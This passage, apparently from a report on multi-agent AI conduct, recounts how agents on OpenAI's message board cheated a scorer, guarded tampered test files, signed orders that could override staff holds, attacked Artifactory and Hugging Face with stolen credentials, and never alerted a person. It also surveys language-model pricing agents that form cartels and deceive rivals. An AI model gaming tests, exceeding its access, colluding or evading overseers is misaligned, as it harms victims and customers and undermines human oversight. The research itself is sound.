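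In the same week as the two reports, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident. Axios also reports that attorneys general in other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and that the company had delayed Astra's release. OpenAI has since released Astra.

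## Warnings, vetoes and signatures on the message board

The agents on OpenAI's message board looked after each other while they cheated. They warned of dangerous experiments, kept backups, objected to risky plans and, by the last day, signed their orders. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these habits from the messages and the agents' transcripts. Most of the habits would be good practice on an engineering team, and the agents developed them in less than five days.

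### Warnings about experiments that ended a run

Early on 9 July, an agent called 10147 asked whether anyone else had seen a strange crash. Its sandbox had failed and then come back in an earlier state, which the agents called a reset. The program it had to attack seemed to have restarted as well. This interested agents with impossible tasks, who hoped a restart would give them an easier version of their own program.

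Some agents tried to cause a reset on purpose. One of them, 62370, asked another, 53927, to volunteer, and its request resembled a decent safety procedure. The volunteer was to save a backup, announce the exact method and try one approach at a time while the rest watched the board. 53927 announced its experiment and promised to report the result, but it never did, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, and one posted "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST".

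The warning was useful because 53927 had announced its method beforehand, so the others knew what to avoid. They became much more careful about forcing resets. This protected their runs, but it also kept more agents working on ways to fool the scorer.

That evening, ARVO66040 told agents to stop a different experiment because its volunteers had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes. The most that stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours was four. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment ended those seven runs, and agents also stopped for other reasons, but ARVO66040 had good reason to be cautious.

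Agents on the board sometimes also warned newcomers not to look at the flag that others had worked out for their task, in case the scorer disqualified them. OpenAI's test had no such check, so the warning may have lowered newcomers' scores. Hearing the warning from many peers added little evidence for it, because their belief came from the same reading of the ExploitGym paper.

### Monitoring the resets

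Unintended resets soon began. Each one wiped an agent's recent work and took its memory back to an earlier point. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents lost 3 to 4 per cent of their activity this way after finding the board. Messages on the board survived the resets, and agents began storing copies of their notes there. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

The agents investigated the resets together. They first suspected that sandboxes were running out of memory, but dropped the idea when many agents reported resets without heavy memory use. An agent, MIFF46393, named the effort RESETWATCH. After two large waves of resets around midnight at the start of 11 July, another agent, NEWSIG, built a system that posted a regular signal to the board. The time the signal stopped would show the others when a reset had happened. It stopped early on 12 July, which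 apparently revealed a minor detail of how resets worked. The investigators counted 1,547 automated messages of this kind.

Two agents wrongly predicted when resets would come. On 9 July OUR057A announced that they came at regular intervals and told others to prepare for the next wave. It did not come, and other agents quickly rejected the theory. After the two large waves, ARC23991NEW predicted another and persuaded other agents, including URI23816B, to speed up their plans. URI23816B was preparing to end its own run in an experiment on the scorer. The wave did not arrive when ARC23991NEW expected it. Researchers planted false alarms elsewhere, but ARC23991NEW apparently believed its own warning.

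Monitoring protected the agents' work from accidental loss, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents also wanted to know whether resets could erase parts of their records. One agent that had already seen its flag considered causing a reset to remove the evidence, though the investigators found no case where an agent managed to trigger one deliberately. The same log could help one agent save its notes and another hide its cheating, and an overseer could not have told from the regular signals which use an agent intended.

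### Owners, holds and a 40-second veto

Hundreds of agents were working on shared files and risked overwriting or duplicating each other's work, so they gave some files an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal or GO to approve one. OpenAI says agents used the board's protocol to "resolve conflicting actions among agents". Between 7 and 13 July they sent 3,810 coordination messages, including plans and assignments, or about 6 per cent of the messages that were not files.

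The rules worked well for one team that had built a replacement for a program in the test. The replacement disappeared from shared storage, and its owner, agent B, did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D tested its copy and recalled that a third agent had once waited before stepping in. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

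The file was a tampered version of OpenAI's test, and neither B nor D had any right to put it there. D was careful by ordinary standards. It respected the owner's role, looked for a precedent and gave others time to object. But B and D's care protected the team from its own mistakes and made the tampering more reliable.

Two other agents agreed to guard a similar file for each other. Each checked that the file was still there and unchanged, so that it would survive if the other agent crashed or stopped. If OpenAI had shut down one agent, the other would have kept the file in place, although neither had resisted its own shutdown.

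The agents often treated silence as consent, which is reasonable only if others have time to answer. In one case, an agent posted a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. Suppose that the one agent with a good objection read the board every ten minutes. It would have had about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the proposal in time:

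40 seconds ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 0.07.

The agents also had no dependable way to enforce a hold, so even those that agreed on their goal could get in each other's way. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway. Another discovered that someone had changed shared code despite its HOLD, so that its next job would run the wrong thing. It suspected recklessness or malice, and decided to change the code back and post a veto.

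### Signatures after a mix-up over names

Holds and approvals also depended on knowing who had posted them, but any agent could post under any name. Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent by accident and triggered something it had not intended. A different agent worried that someone might do this on purpose, since "names can be posted by anyone".

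According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had a working attack on Artifactory at 03:06 but held back until other agents signaled them. At about 07:33, CDA23, an important coordinator of that attack, announced that future GO messages would need a signature.

A digital signature relies on a pair of matching keys. The sender keeps one private and publishes the other. The sender uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes the message or signs it with a different key, the check fails.

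At least 19 agents posted public keys, all within about two and a quarter hours, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. That is less than 1 per cent of the week's messages, excluding files, but signing began only on the last day and some agents reserved it for important decisions. One created its keys specifically for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. Another checked the first signed message and two later ones, then posted that it had verified the signatures and authorised the next step.

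The attack on Artifactory went ahead at 08:46 and gave the agents administrator access again. Nine agents had posted keys by then. OpenAI does not report whether the signal to attack came in a signed message, so the signatures may not have affected the outcome. But they made it easier for agents to follow orders from a coordinator they had never met.

Signing protected the agents from impostors and from confusion over names. It could also have made the attack harder for OpenAI to stop. If staff had posted a HOLD in a coordinator's name, an agent that checked signatures would have ignored it.

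However, the signatures proved only that a message came from whoever had first published the key under that name, not that the sender had any right to give orders. A signature from Andy would have let Doug and Mira trace an instruction to the person they worked for, whereas every signature on OpenAI's board led back to an agent that had chosen its own name.

The scheme also failed when agents did not use it properly. One agent saw a message that appeared to be signed by FRESHX, considered checking the signature, and ran the script without doing so. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. The message may well have been genuine, but a forged signature would have worked equally well on this agent, and an unsigned message might have made it hesitate longer.

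### Pressure on agents to give up their runs

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot normally learn how the scorer works. But the board let an agent that was about to submit arrange for information to reach the others afterwards. URI23816B did this on 11 July, using suggestions and files from perhaps a dozen or more agents, and the others learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent working alone could not have used that information, because it would already have finished by the time it got it.

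Agents were sometimes blunt when they asked for volunteers to end their runs. One agent still had a very large budget when it agreed, after peers told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". The investigators could not find out what happened to its experiment.

KAM1196A had volunteered for a sacrifice, promising to bring down its own target program. At first it reasoned, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay by two hours, and ARVO36861B pressed it to keep its commitment. While it waited, KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, writing, "We'll honor."

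Wijk and colleagues are not certain that KAM1196A carried out the experiment. They also had to join two parts of ARVO36861B's message and may have matched them wrongly. But in its reasoning, KAM1196A treated a promise to its peers as binding even when it wanted to back out.

Keeping promises is normally a virtue, and groups that defend themselves depend on it. But OpenAI had started these runs to measure what its models could do, so an agent that spent its run on the group was giving away something that belonged to OpenAI. The promise was also based on bad information, since KAM1196A was not "poisoned" and could still lose its score.

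Peers could also pressure a hesitant agent with a short deadline, as with the six-minute deadline during the attack on Hugging Face. Like the 40-second veto, such a deadline leaves the agent little chance to consult anyone else. A careful agent should therefore treat urgency as a reason to stop, as Mira did when someone claiming to be Andy demanded quick action by email.

### A veto, a refusal and an alarm that reached the wrong audience

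In a few cases the agents' rules or scruples protected people outside the group. One agent found the login for an email account in a sandbox the agents had broken into. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that contacting a real researcher this way might count as social engineering, so it asked the others for "CONSENT_or_VETO". An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea and advised getting data only through Hugging Face. The first agent accepted at once: "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

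The veto prevented an attempt to manipulate the dataset's owner. Yet 38148C appears to be the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and so enabled the attack. It objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company, and its advice directed the other agent back towards the company they were attacking.

One agent refused to take part at all because it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. A second agent had a key that would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It didn't use the key because of the ethical risk, but it kept investigating with stolen credentials.

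These refusals limited what the agents themselves did but did not help Hugging Face find the intruders. In another case, an agent saw a private key exposed in a log and rightly called for urgent containment, since anyone who copied the key could misuse it. But the agent posted its alarm to the message board, where hundreds of agents were sharing stolen credentials, and did not alert anyone who could replace the key.

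### Why no agent alerted a person

Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to tell a person about the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. It flagged ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, less than half a per cent of the transcripts. The agents in those cases considered telling someone, but none tried to.

The classifier, which also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, may have missed some cases, particularly where an agent only briefly considered contacting OpenAI or Hugging Face. Actual contact would probably have left clearer traces, so the finding that no agent made contact is more reliable than the count of agents that considered it.

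From the agents' reasoning, an AI analyst identified three main reasons for not reporting. One was that some agents thought reporting was not their task. For example, one agent noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them and decided that this was not its job.

Other agents saw no easy way to reach a person. One recognised "a massive real HF security breach artifact" and asked itself, "We can notify? No user." It decided not to use the secrets it had found. Another was confident that agents were using someone else's data without permission and considered stopping, but concluded it could not report this externally. Neither agent looked for a way to report what it had found.

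This excuse is partly fair. The agents were taking an automated test with no user to answer them, and using a stolen email account to raise the alarm would have been another intrusion. But agents on the board spent days looking for ways past a scorer, and many had found ways to reach the internet. They could have put some of that effort into finding someone to tell. OpenAI's plan of action does not include a channel for agents to report each other. Such a channel would help an agent that wants to report but sees no way to. An agent that thinks reporting is someone else's job would also need instructions or training to use it.

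The third reason was that some agents took their concerns to the board and treated it as a reasonable authority. The agent that called for containment of the exposed key and the agent that asked permission to send an email both recognised that something might be wrong. They looked for a second opinion there, but the peers they asked were already involved in the attack.

### Permission from the wrong source

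The agents' habits mostly protected them from dangers that their own cheating had created. An agent that attempted its task honestly would have had no reason to fear disqualification or to crash its own program, and it would not have needed a secure way to receive orders for an attack on Artifactory. The agents did protect each other, so this was protective coordination, but it also helped them continue an attack that harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face.

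The rules did not require agents to ask whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had agreed. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not forbid using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to see what they opened. Members of a team with a legitimate purpose can reasonably take a lack of objections to mean that work may go on, but this agent took the silence of other intruders as permission to use someone else's account.

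This way of thinking even affected an AI analyst. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a misleadingly described change to Hugging Face's private code. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the board. That approval came from other agents, which had no more right to Hugging Face's code than it did. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was deliberately playing down the deception.

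Training agents out of these habits would be a mistake. Without the veto, an agent might have emailed the dataset's owner, and without warnings, agents in an honest project would repeat each other's accidents. The same practices would support human oversight if they involved a person with authority. OpenAI could issue the signing keys itself, send reset reports to its engineers, and block risky proposals unless a named employee explicitly approves them.

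Under that last rule, the agent that allowed 40 seconds for a veto would have had to wait for an employee to answer, perhaps overnight. Some useful work would take longer. The employee would also have to recognise what the agents were asking for and be willing to refuse, unlike the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

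## Pricing agents that learn not to compete

Agents on OpenAI's message board could ignore a HOLD without penalty, but sellers can always punish a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. Experiments suggest that pricing agents can learn to use this threat without instruction, and that language models reach high prices much faster than the simpler programs economists tested first.

### How patient the sellers must be

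The earlier example of two sellers used invented profits, but a more general rule comes from a game economists call repeated Bertrand competition. In each period, n sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them equally. All the sellers have the same costs, and each can see every price before the next period begins.

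Suppose the sellers all charge the price a monopolist would choose. Together they earn M per period, so each earns M/n. They follow a trigger strategy, so after any price cut everyone sells at cost for ever and earns nothing. If δ is again the weight a seller gives to the next period's money, keeping the high price is worth

(M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n) / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent takes all the customers and earns almost M, but only once. Keeping the high price is therefore at least as profitable if

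(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and eight need at least 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Larger groups need more patience because cheating is more tempting. A cheater earns eight times its usual income for one period in a group of eight, compared with three times in a group of three.

Discounting seldom prevents collusion between software agents. If a firm discounts money at 10 per cent a year and its agent changes its price every hour, δ is about 0.99999. Slow detection is more of a problem. If the other sellers take d periods to notice a price cut, the cheater has the whole market for d periods, and the condition becomes δᵈ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With eight sellers and a delay of ten periods, the minimum δ rises from 0.875 to about 0.987.

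The condition shows that a high price can last, but not that sellers will reach it. Selling at cost in every period is also stable, since no seller gains by raising its price alone. Experiments are needed to find out which prices learning agents end up charging.

### Q-learning and a forced price cut

The classic experiment uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a score for every combination of a situation and an action. In the pricing game, the situation is the set of prices from the last period and the action is the agent's next price. The score estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the agent adjusts the score it has just relied on:

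new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single result moves the score. Suppose the old score is 600, the profit is 34, the best score in the new situation is 620, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The latest result gives an estimated value of 34 + 0.95 × 620 = 623, so the score rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 623, or about 603. The agent has no instructions about agreements or punishment. It usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes.

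In a 2020 study, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two such agents compete. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. The economists ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

The two products differed slightly, so a price cut won over some of the rival's customers but not all. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* gives the demand formula, from which one can calculate the benchmarks. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers that look only at the current period charge about 1.47, and each earns 22.3 if the formula is scaled to 100 potential sales. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 33.7 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the agents landed between these points with a profit-gain index:

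profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An average profit of 32 would give a profit gain of (32 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or 85 per cent. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the agents' profit gain was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, probably because coordination is harder to learn in a larger group. Impatience is an unlikely reason, since the agents' δ was 0.95, well above the 0.75 that the simple condition requires for four sellers.

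High profits do not show why prices stay high, so the economists tested how the agents responded to a price cut. After the agents had finished learning, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and over the following several periods both prices climbed back to roughly where they had started. In this market, a seller that drops from the monopoly price to 1.66 earns about 41 for one period instead of 34, so the cut would be profitable if the rival ignored it. The rival's retaliation usually made it unprofitable.

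### Punishment or poor learning

An agent can also charge too much because it has learned badly. If it stops experimenting before it has tried enough low prices, it may never discover that undercutting pays. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to a 2023 study by Abada and Lambin. Customers pay the same whether agents overcharge by mistake or through a working strategy, but the remedy differs. More experimentation would correct the mistake, but it might help agents with a working strategy find a better one.

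The forced price cut is good evidence against the idea that the agents just didn't know about low prices, because such agents would have no reason to answer a rival's cut and then return to the high price a few periods later. Calvano and colleagues also found that the profit gain shrank when they made the agents put less weight on future profits, as expected if later punishment deters cheating. Poorly trained agents might still retaliate by accident, because they rarely meet a sudden price cut late in training and their scores for that situation may be out of date. But accidents are unlikely to produce the same orderly retaliation and recovery in run after run.

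However, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which collusion between Q-learning agents proved fragile when they met new rivals, because each agent had adapted to the partner it trained with. Such agents also need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily. Each has something that works like a punishment strategy against one familiar opponent, but a firm would be unwise to use it in a real market.

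### Pricing by language models

A language model needs no training in a particular market, because its training text already includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's team had used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. The agents could look up the last 100 periods of prices, along with their own sales and profits, and could write plans for themselves to use in the next period. They could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no hint of cooperation or retaliation and no mention that the competitor was also a program.

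The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents given the first version also answered correctly when asked about undercutting, so being told about it does not explain the gap. A merchant could therefore raise prices for everyone by adding a harmless-looking sentence to its agent's instructions.

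Some prices went above the monopoly level, where a lower price would have been better for both sellers and for their customers. A well-run cartel would not price that high, so this result also gives some support to the objection about poor learning.

Fish and colleagues then examined the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. The researchers had also deleted the agent's other notes, which may account for part of the change but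 cannot explain why the two kinds of sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

The agents retaliated only mildly. When a competitor's price fell by 1.00, an agent with the first version of the instructions lowered its own next price by about 0.10, and an agent with the second version by about 0.02. By a rough calculation, this would do little to deter price cuts. A seller that cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66 for one period would gain about 7.5. At the higher measured rate, its competitor would respond with a cut of less than 0.03, which would fade and cost the first seller less than 3 in total. The rate is an average over ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, the agents seem to have kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because any of them was ready to retaliate strongly.

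The results held when demand was noisy, when one product was better than the other, and when the researchers switched to the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic. Merchants can't settle whether a model will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

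### Sellers that can talk to each other

Agents with a private channel don't have to infer each other's intentions from prices. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each buying at a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the niches. By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

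Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they had competed down to 10. A shared price that stayed far above 10 would be much stronger evidence, and forcing one agent to cut its price would show whether the others punish it.

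Under the simple condition, collusion should get harder as the group grows from three to eight. Cahyono cites a 2026 study in which adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though not with every added seller. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than the condition suggests, since they tend to arrive at the same price. That similarity can also hurt them. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all chose the same strategy, defected at the same moment and did badly.

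Agents can also collude over who gets to trade. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes agents that negotiated and enforced price floors in an auction and took turns at the profitable trades, although no prompt had suggested it. On the paper's scale, 75 per cent of Grok 4's games were seriously illegal, as were 32 per cent of those played by Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning. Taking turns is harder to spot than a common price, because the seller who wins any single round appears to have won fairly.

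### Cartels in a vending-machine competition

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, resembles running a real business more closely. An agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year and handles stock, suppliers, prices and fees, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can message and trade with each other. The profile *Andon Labs* reports that the instructions for the model Claude Mythos Preview threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

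Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, and Futurism reports that bottled water rose to $3. Its successor, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it asked itself, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so for fear of being caught, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

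The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, as NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 Shows Increased Deception and Price Fixing* also notes. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive at best. NeuronFeed adds that Fable 5 refused to join a cartel while planning to match the others' prices anyway, so someone who read only its messages would have thought it was competing.

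These cartels were often short-lived. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Andon Labs says that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If so, Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to win all the customers instead of a third, and nearly tripled its profit until the others reacted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 had recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but still proposed price floors later.

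An agent that breaks its cartel agreements helps customers, though hardly out of concern for them. The number of cartels is therefore a misleading measure of Opus 5's loyalty to its principals, since the model was willing both to collude with its rivals and to deceive them.

According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic found that the business-skills training it used for Opus 4.7 contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped that training for Opus 4.8. This fits the results from Andon Labs, where Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but negotiated worse and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. Anthropic's explanation concerns dishonesty in general and does not mention cartels. Opus 4.8 still formed some cartels, so dropping the training did not remove the tendency.

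It is also unclear how well the results predict conduct in a real shop. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. A model that knows this might treat a cartel as a legitimate move in a game, like a bluff in poker. Or it might behave better than usual because it expects the simulation to punish misconduct, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did.

### Public rules with a referee

Restating the rules may achieve little if agents collude despite knowing them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in January 2026 using Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price depends on the total. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had found that firms run by language models and selling several products divided the market among themselves without being told to and without messaging each other directly.

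Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions over 90 runs each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a program enforced a governance graph, which is a public rulebook that lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it from one state to another, the sanctions, and the ways to return to good standing. The program assessed firms using public market results, imposed only sanctions from the rulebook, and recorded each one in a log that nobody could alter. It never changed a firm's decisions directly.

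Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs (50 per cent) without rules and in 5 of 90 (5.6 per cent) with the referee. Average severity on the study's scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. Unlike a sanction, a ban in a prompt does not make collusion less profitable.

The referee must see the whole market and penalise every firm in it. A platform that hosts the sellers could do this, but a single firm could not. The referee also judges firms by signs of market division, such as how far each specialises in one product. Agents that learned which signs it looks for might divide the market without producing them, and the study's severity scale, which relies on similar signs, could then miss the division.

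### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Sanctions work by making collusion unprofitable, but agents may keep colluding out of habit. Cahyono tested this in October 2026 with a game in which pairs of agents examined computer code and then decided whether to accept each other's conclusions. A rule let agents accept only after receiving the other's complete log, but every log was too long for the channel between them, so an agent that followed the rule always had to reject. Each agent earned 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work. Most work was correct, so accepting without the log usually earned the points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

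New agents obey the rule at first, then follow it less strictly as the rewards accumulate. Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents from each of three models, saved each pair's history once the pair had colluded twice, and then resumed from that history with one thing changed.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
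| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all, so the reward started the behaviour but the agents' memories kept it going. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn," and then accepted.

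The result for the unexplained penalty is the most surprising. With the penalty, accepting correct work earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it, and accepting faulty work was worse than rejecting it. The agents therefore had nothing to gain by colluding, but they mostly continued, whereas a cartel that depends on profit should have collapsed.

Replacing one of the agents did not reliably help either. When the reward was removed, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward stayed in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 pairs where the newcomer came from a different model. Unlike with the Q-learning agents,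 what these agents had learned did not depend on a particular partner.

Removing the reason for the behaviour did work. When Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs could pass, the agents read them and went back to rejecting faulty work almost every time. OpenAI's agents on the message board had also faced tasks they could not complete as intended, so checking whether a rule can be followed may prevent more trouble than punishing agents that break it.

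This is weaker evidence about price cartels. Cahyono tried two market games with GPT-6-Luna but could not use them, because fresh agents did not start out competing, so he had no honest behaviour for comparison. Accepting a good summary when the full log cannot arrive is also a fairly sensible response to a bad rule. The agents did obvious harm only when they kept accepting summaries after the reward for doing so had ended.

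### Training agents to insist on evidence

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of game to train an agent out of the habit. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Here p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An obedient agent was repeatedly told that its verdict had been wrong.

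One could penalise an agent for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Accepting without evidence still pays unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

This is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95. The penalty has to be larger for more competent agents because their work is rarely faulty, so blind trust seldom goes wrong.

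Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for basing their verdicts on evidence. When an agent had the complete log, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. When it did not, rejecting the work earned 0 and accepting it lost 1, whether or not the work was good. They also rewarded agents for doing their own tasks well, so that they would not become strict reviewers who did poor work themselves.

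After 192 training interactions, the open model Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 1.0 per cent of episodes, down from 65.0 per cent. Its success rate at its own tasks did not detectably change, at 86.5 per cent compared with 87.0 before training. It still accepted 92 per cent of the time once the complete log arrived, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained agent, it accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, even though its partner behaved as before.

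That last result matters for markets, where nobody trains all the sellers. One seller that refuses to collude can break up a cartel, and Cahyono cites a 2025 study in which a single participant with a suitable learning strategy disrupted algorithmic collusion. But the training signal relied on a program that could check whether a log had arrived, and nobody can tell from a price alone how the seller chose it. A trainer could reward competitive prices in a simulated market with known costs and demand, but the training might not carry over to markets where both are unknown.

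### What carries over to shared defence

A group that shuns an attacker needs some of the same machinery as a cartel. Its members must notice when someone breaks ranks and respond in a way that makes it unprofitable. Suppose agents from different companies exchange warnings about attackers. Investigating and sharing costs each member c per period, and the others' warnings are worth v to it. A member that stops contributing saves c once, then loses access to the warnings. Contributing is at least as good if

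(v − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ v, which means δ ≥ c/v.

Slow detection makes free-riding more attractive here, as in a cartel. But a larger group makes it less attractive, because all members can use the same warning, whereas sellers in a cartel divide a fixed profit and are more tempted to cheat as their number grows. If each other member's warnings are worth 1 and a member loses 1 by contributing, a group of three needs a δ of 1/2 and a group of eight needs only 1/7. For sellers, the corresponding figures were 0.67 and 0.875. The advantage of a larger group shrinks if members mostly repeat each other's warnings, and it can disappear if many of the warnings are false.

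Cartels and defensive groups also punish different targets. A cartel punishes its own members for giving customers a better deal, and the price war costs the punishers money. A defensive group mainly excludes an outsider, and it loses little by doing so if the outsider really is an attacker. This makes exclusion easier to keep up, but also easier to use carelessly. A seller can see from the listings that a rival has cut its price, while an accusation of bad conduct may be invented, like the one that drew 299 comments on Microsoft's platform. The punishments Calvano's agents learned faded after several periods. A block that expires unless a person renews it would similarly limit the damage from a mistake.

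The forced price cut has a counterpart in a defensive group. Staff at the company with three mail agents could secretly instruct the purchasing agent to answer the blocked sender, then watch the other two. If those two removed the purchasing agent from the noticeboard, staff would know that the group enforces its rule. But the agents would react the same way whether the sender was a fraudster or an auditor. In a market, punishment is strong evidence of collusion because sellers have few innocent reasons to punish a low price, whereas defenders have a good reason to punish a member who lets an attacker in.

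## Measuring collusion inside a cooperative team

When agents on a team share an assigned goal, an auditor can compare the team's result with the one the goal called for, much as the profit-gain index compares sellers' profits with a benchmark. *Colosseum* (February 2026) is a framework for auditing teams this way.

### What counts as a colluding coalition

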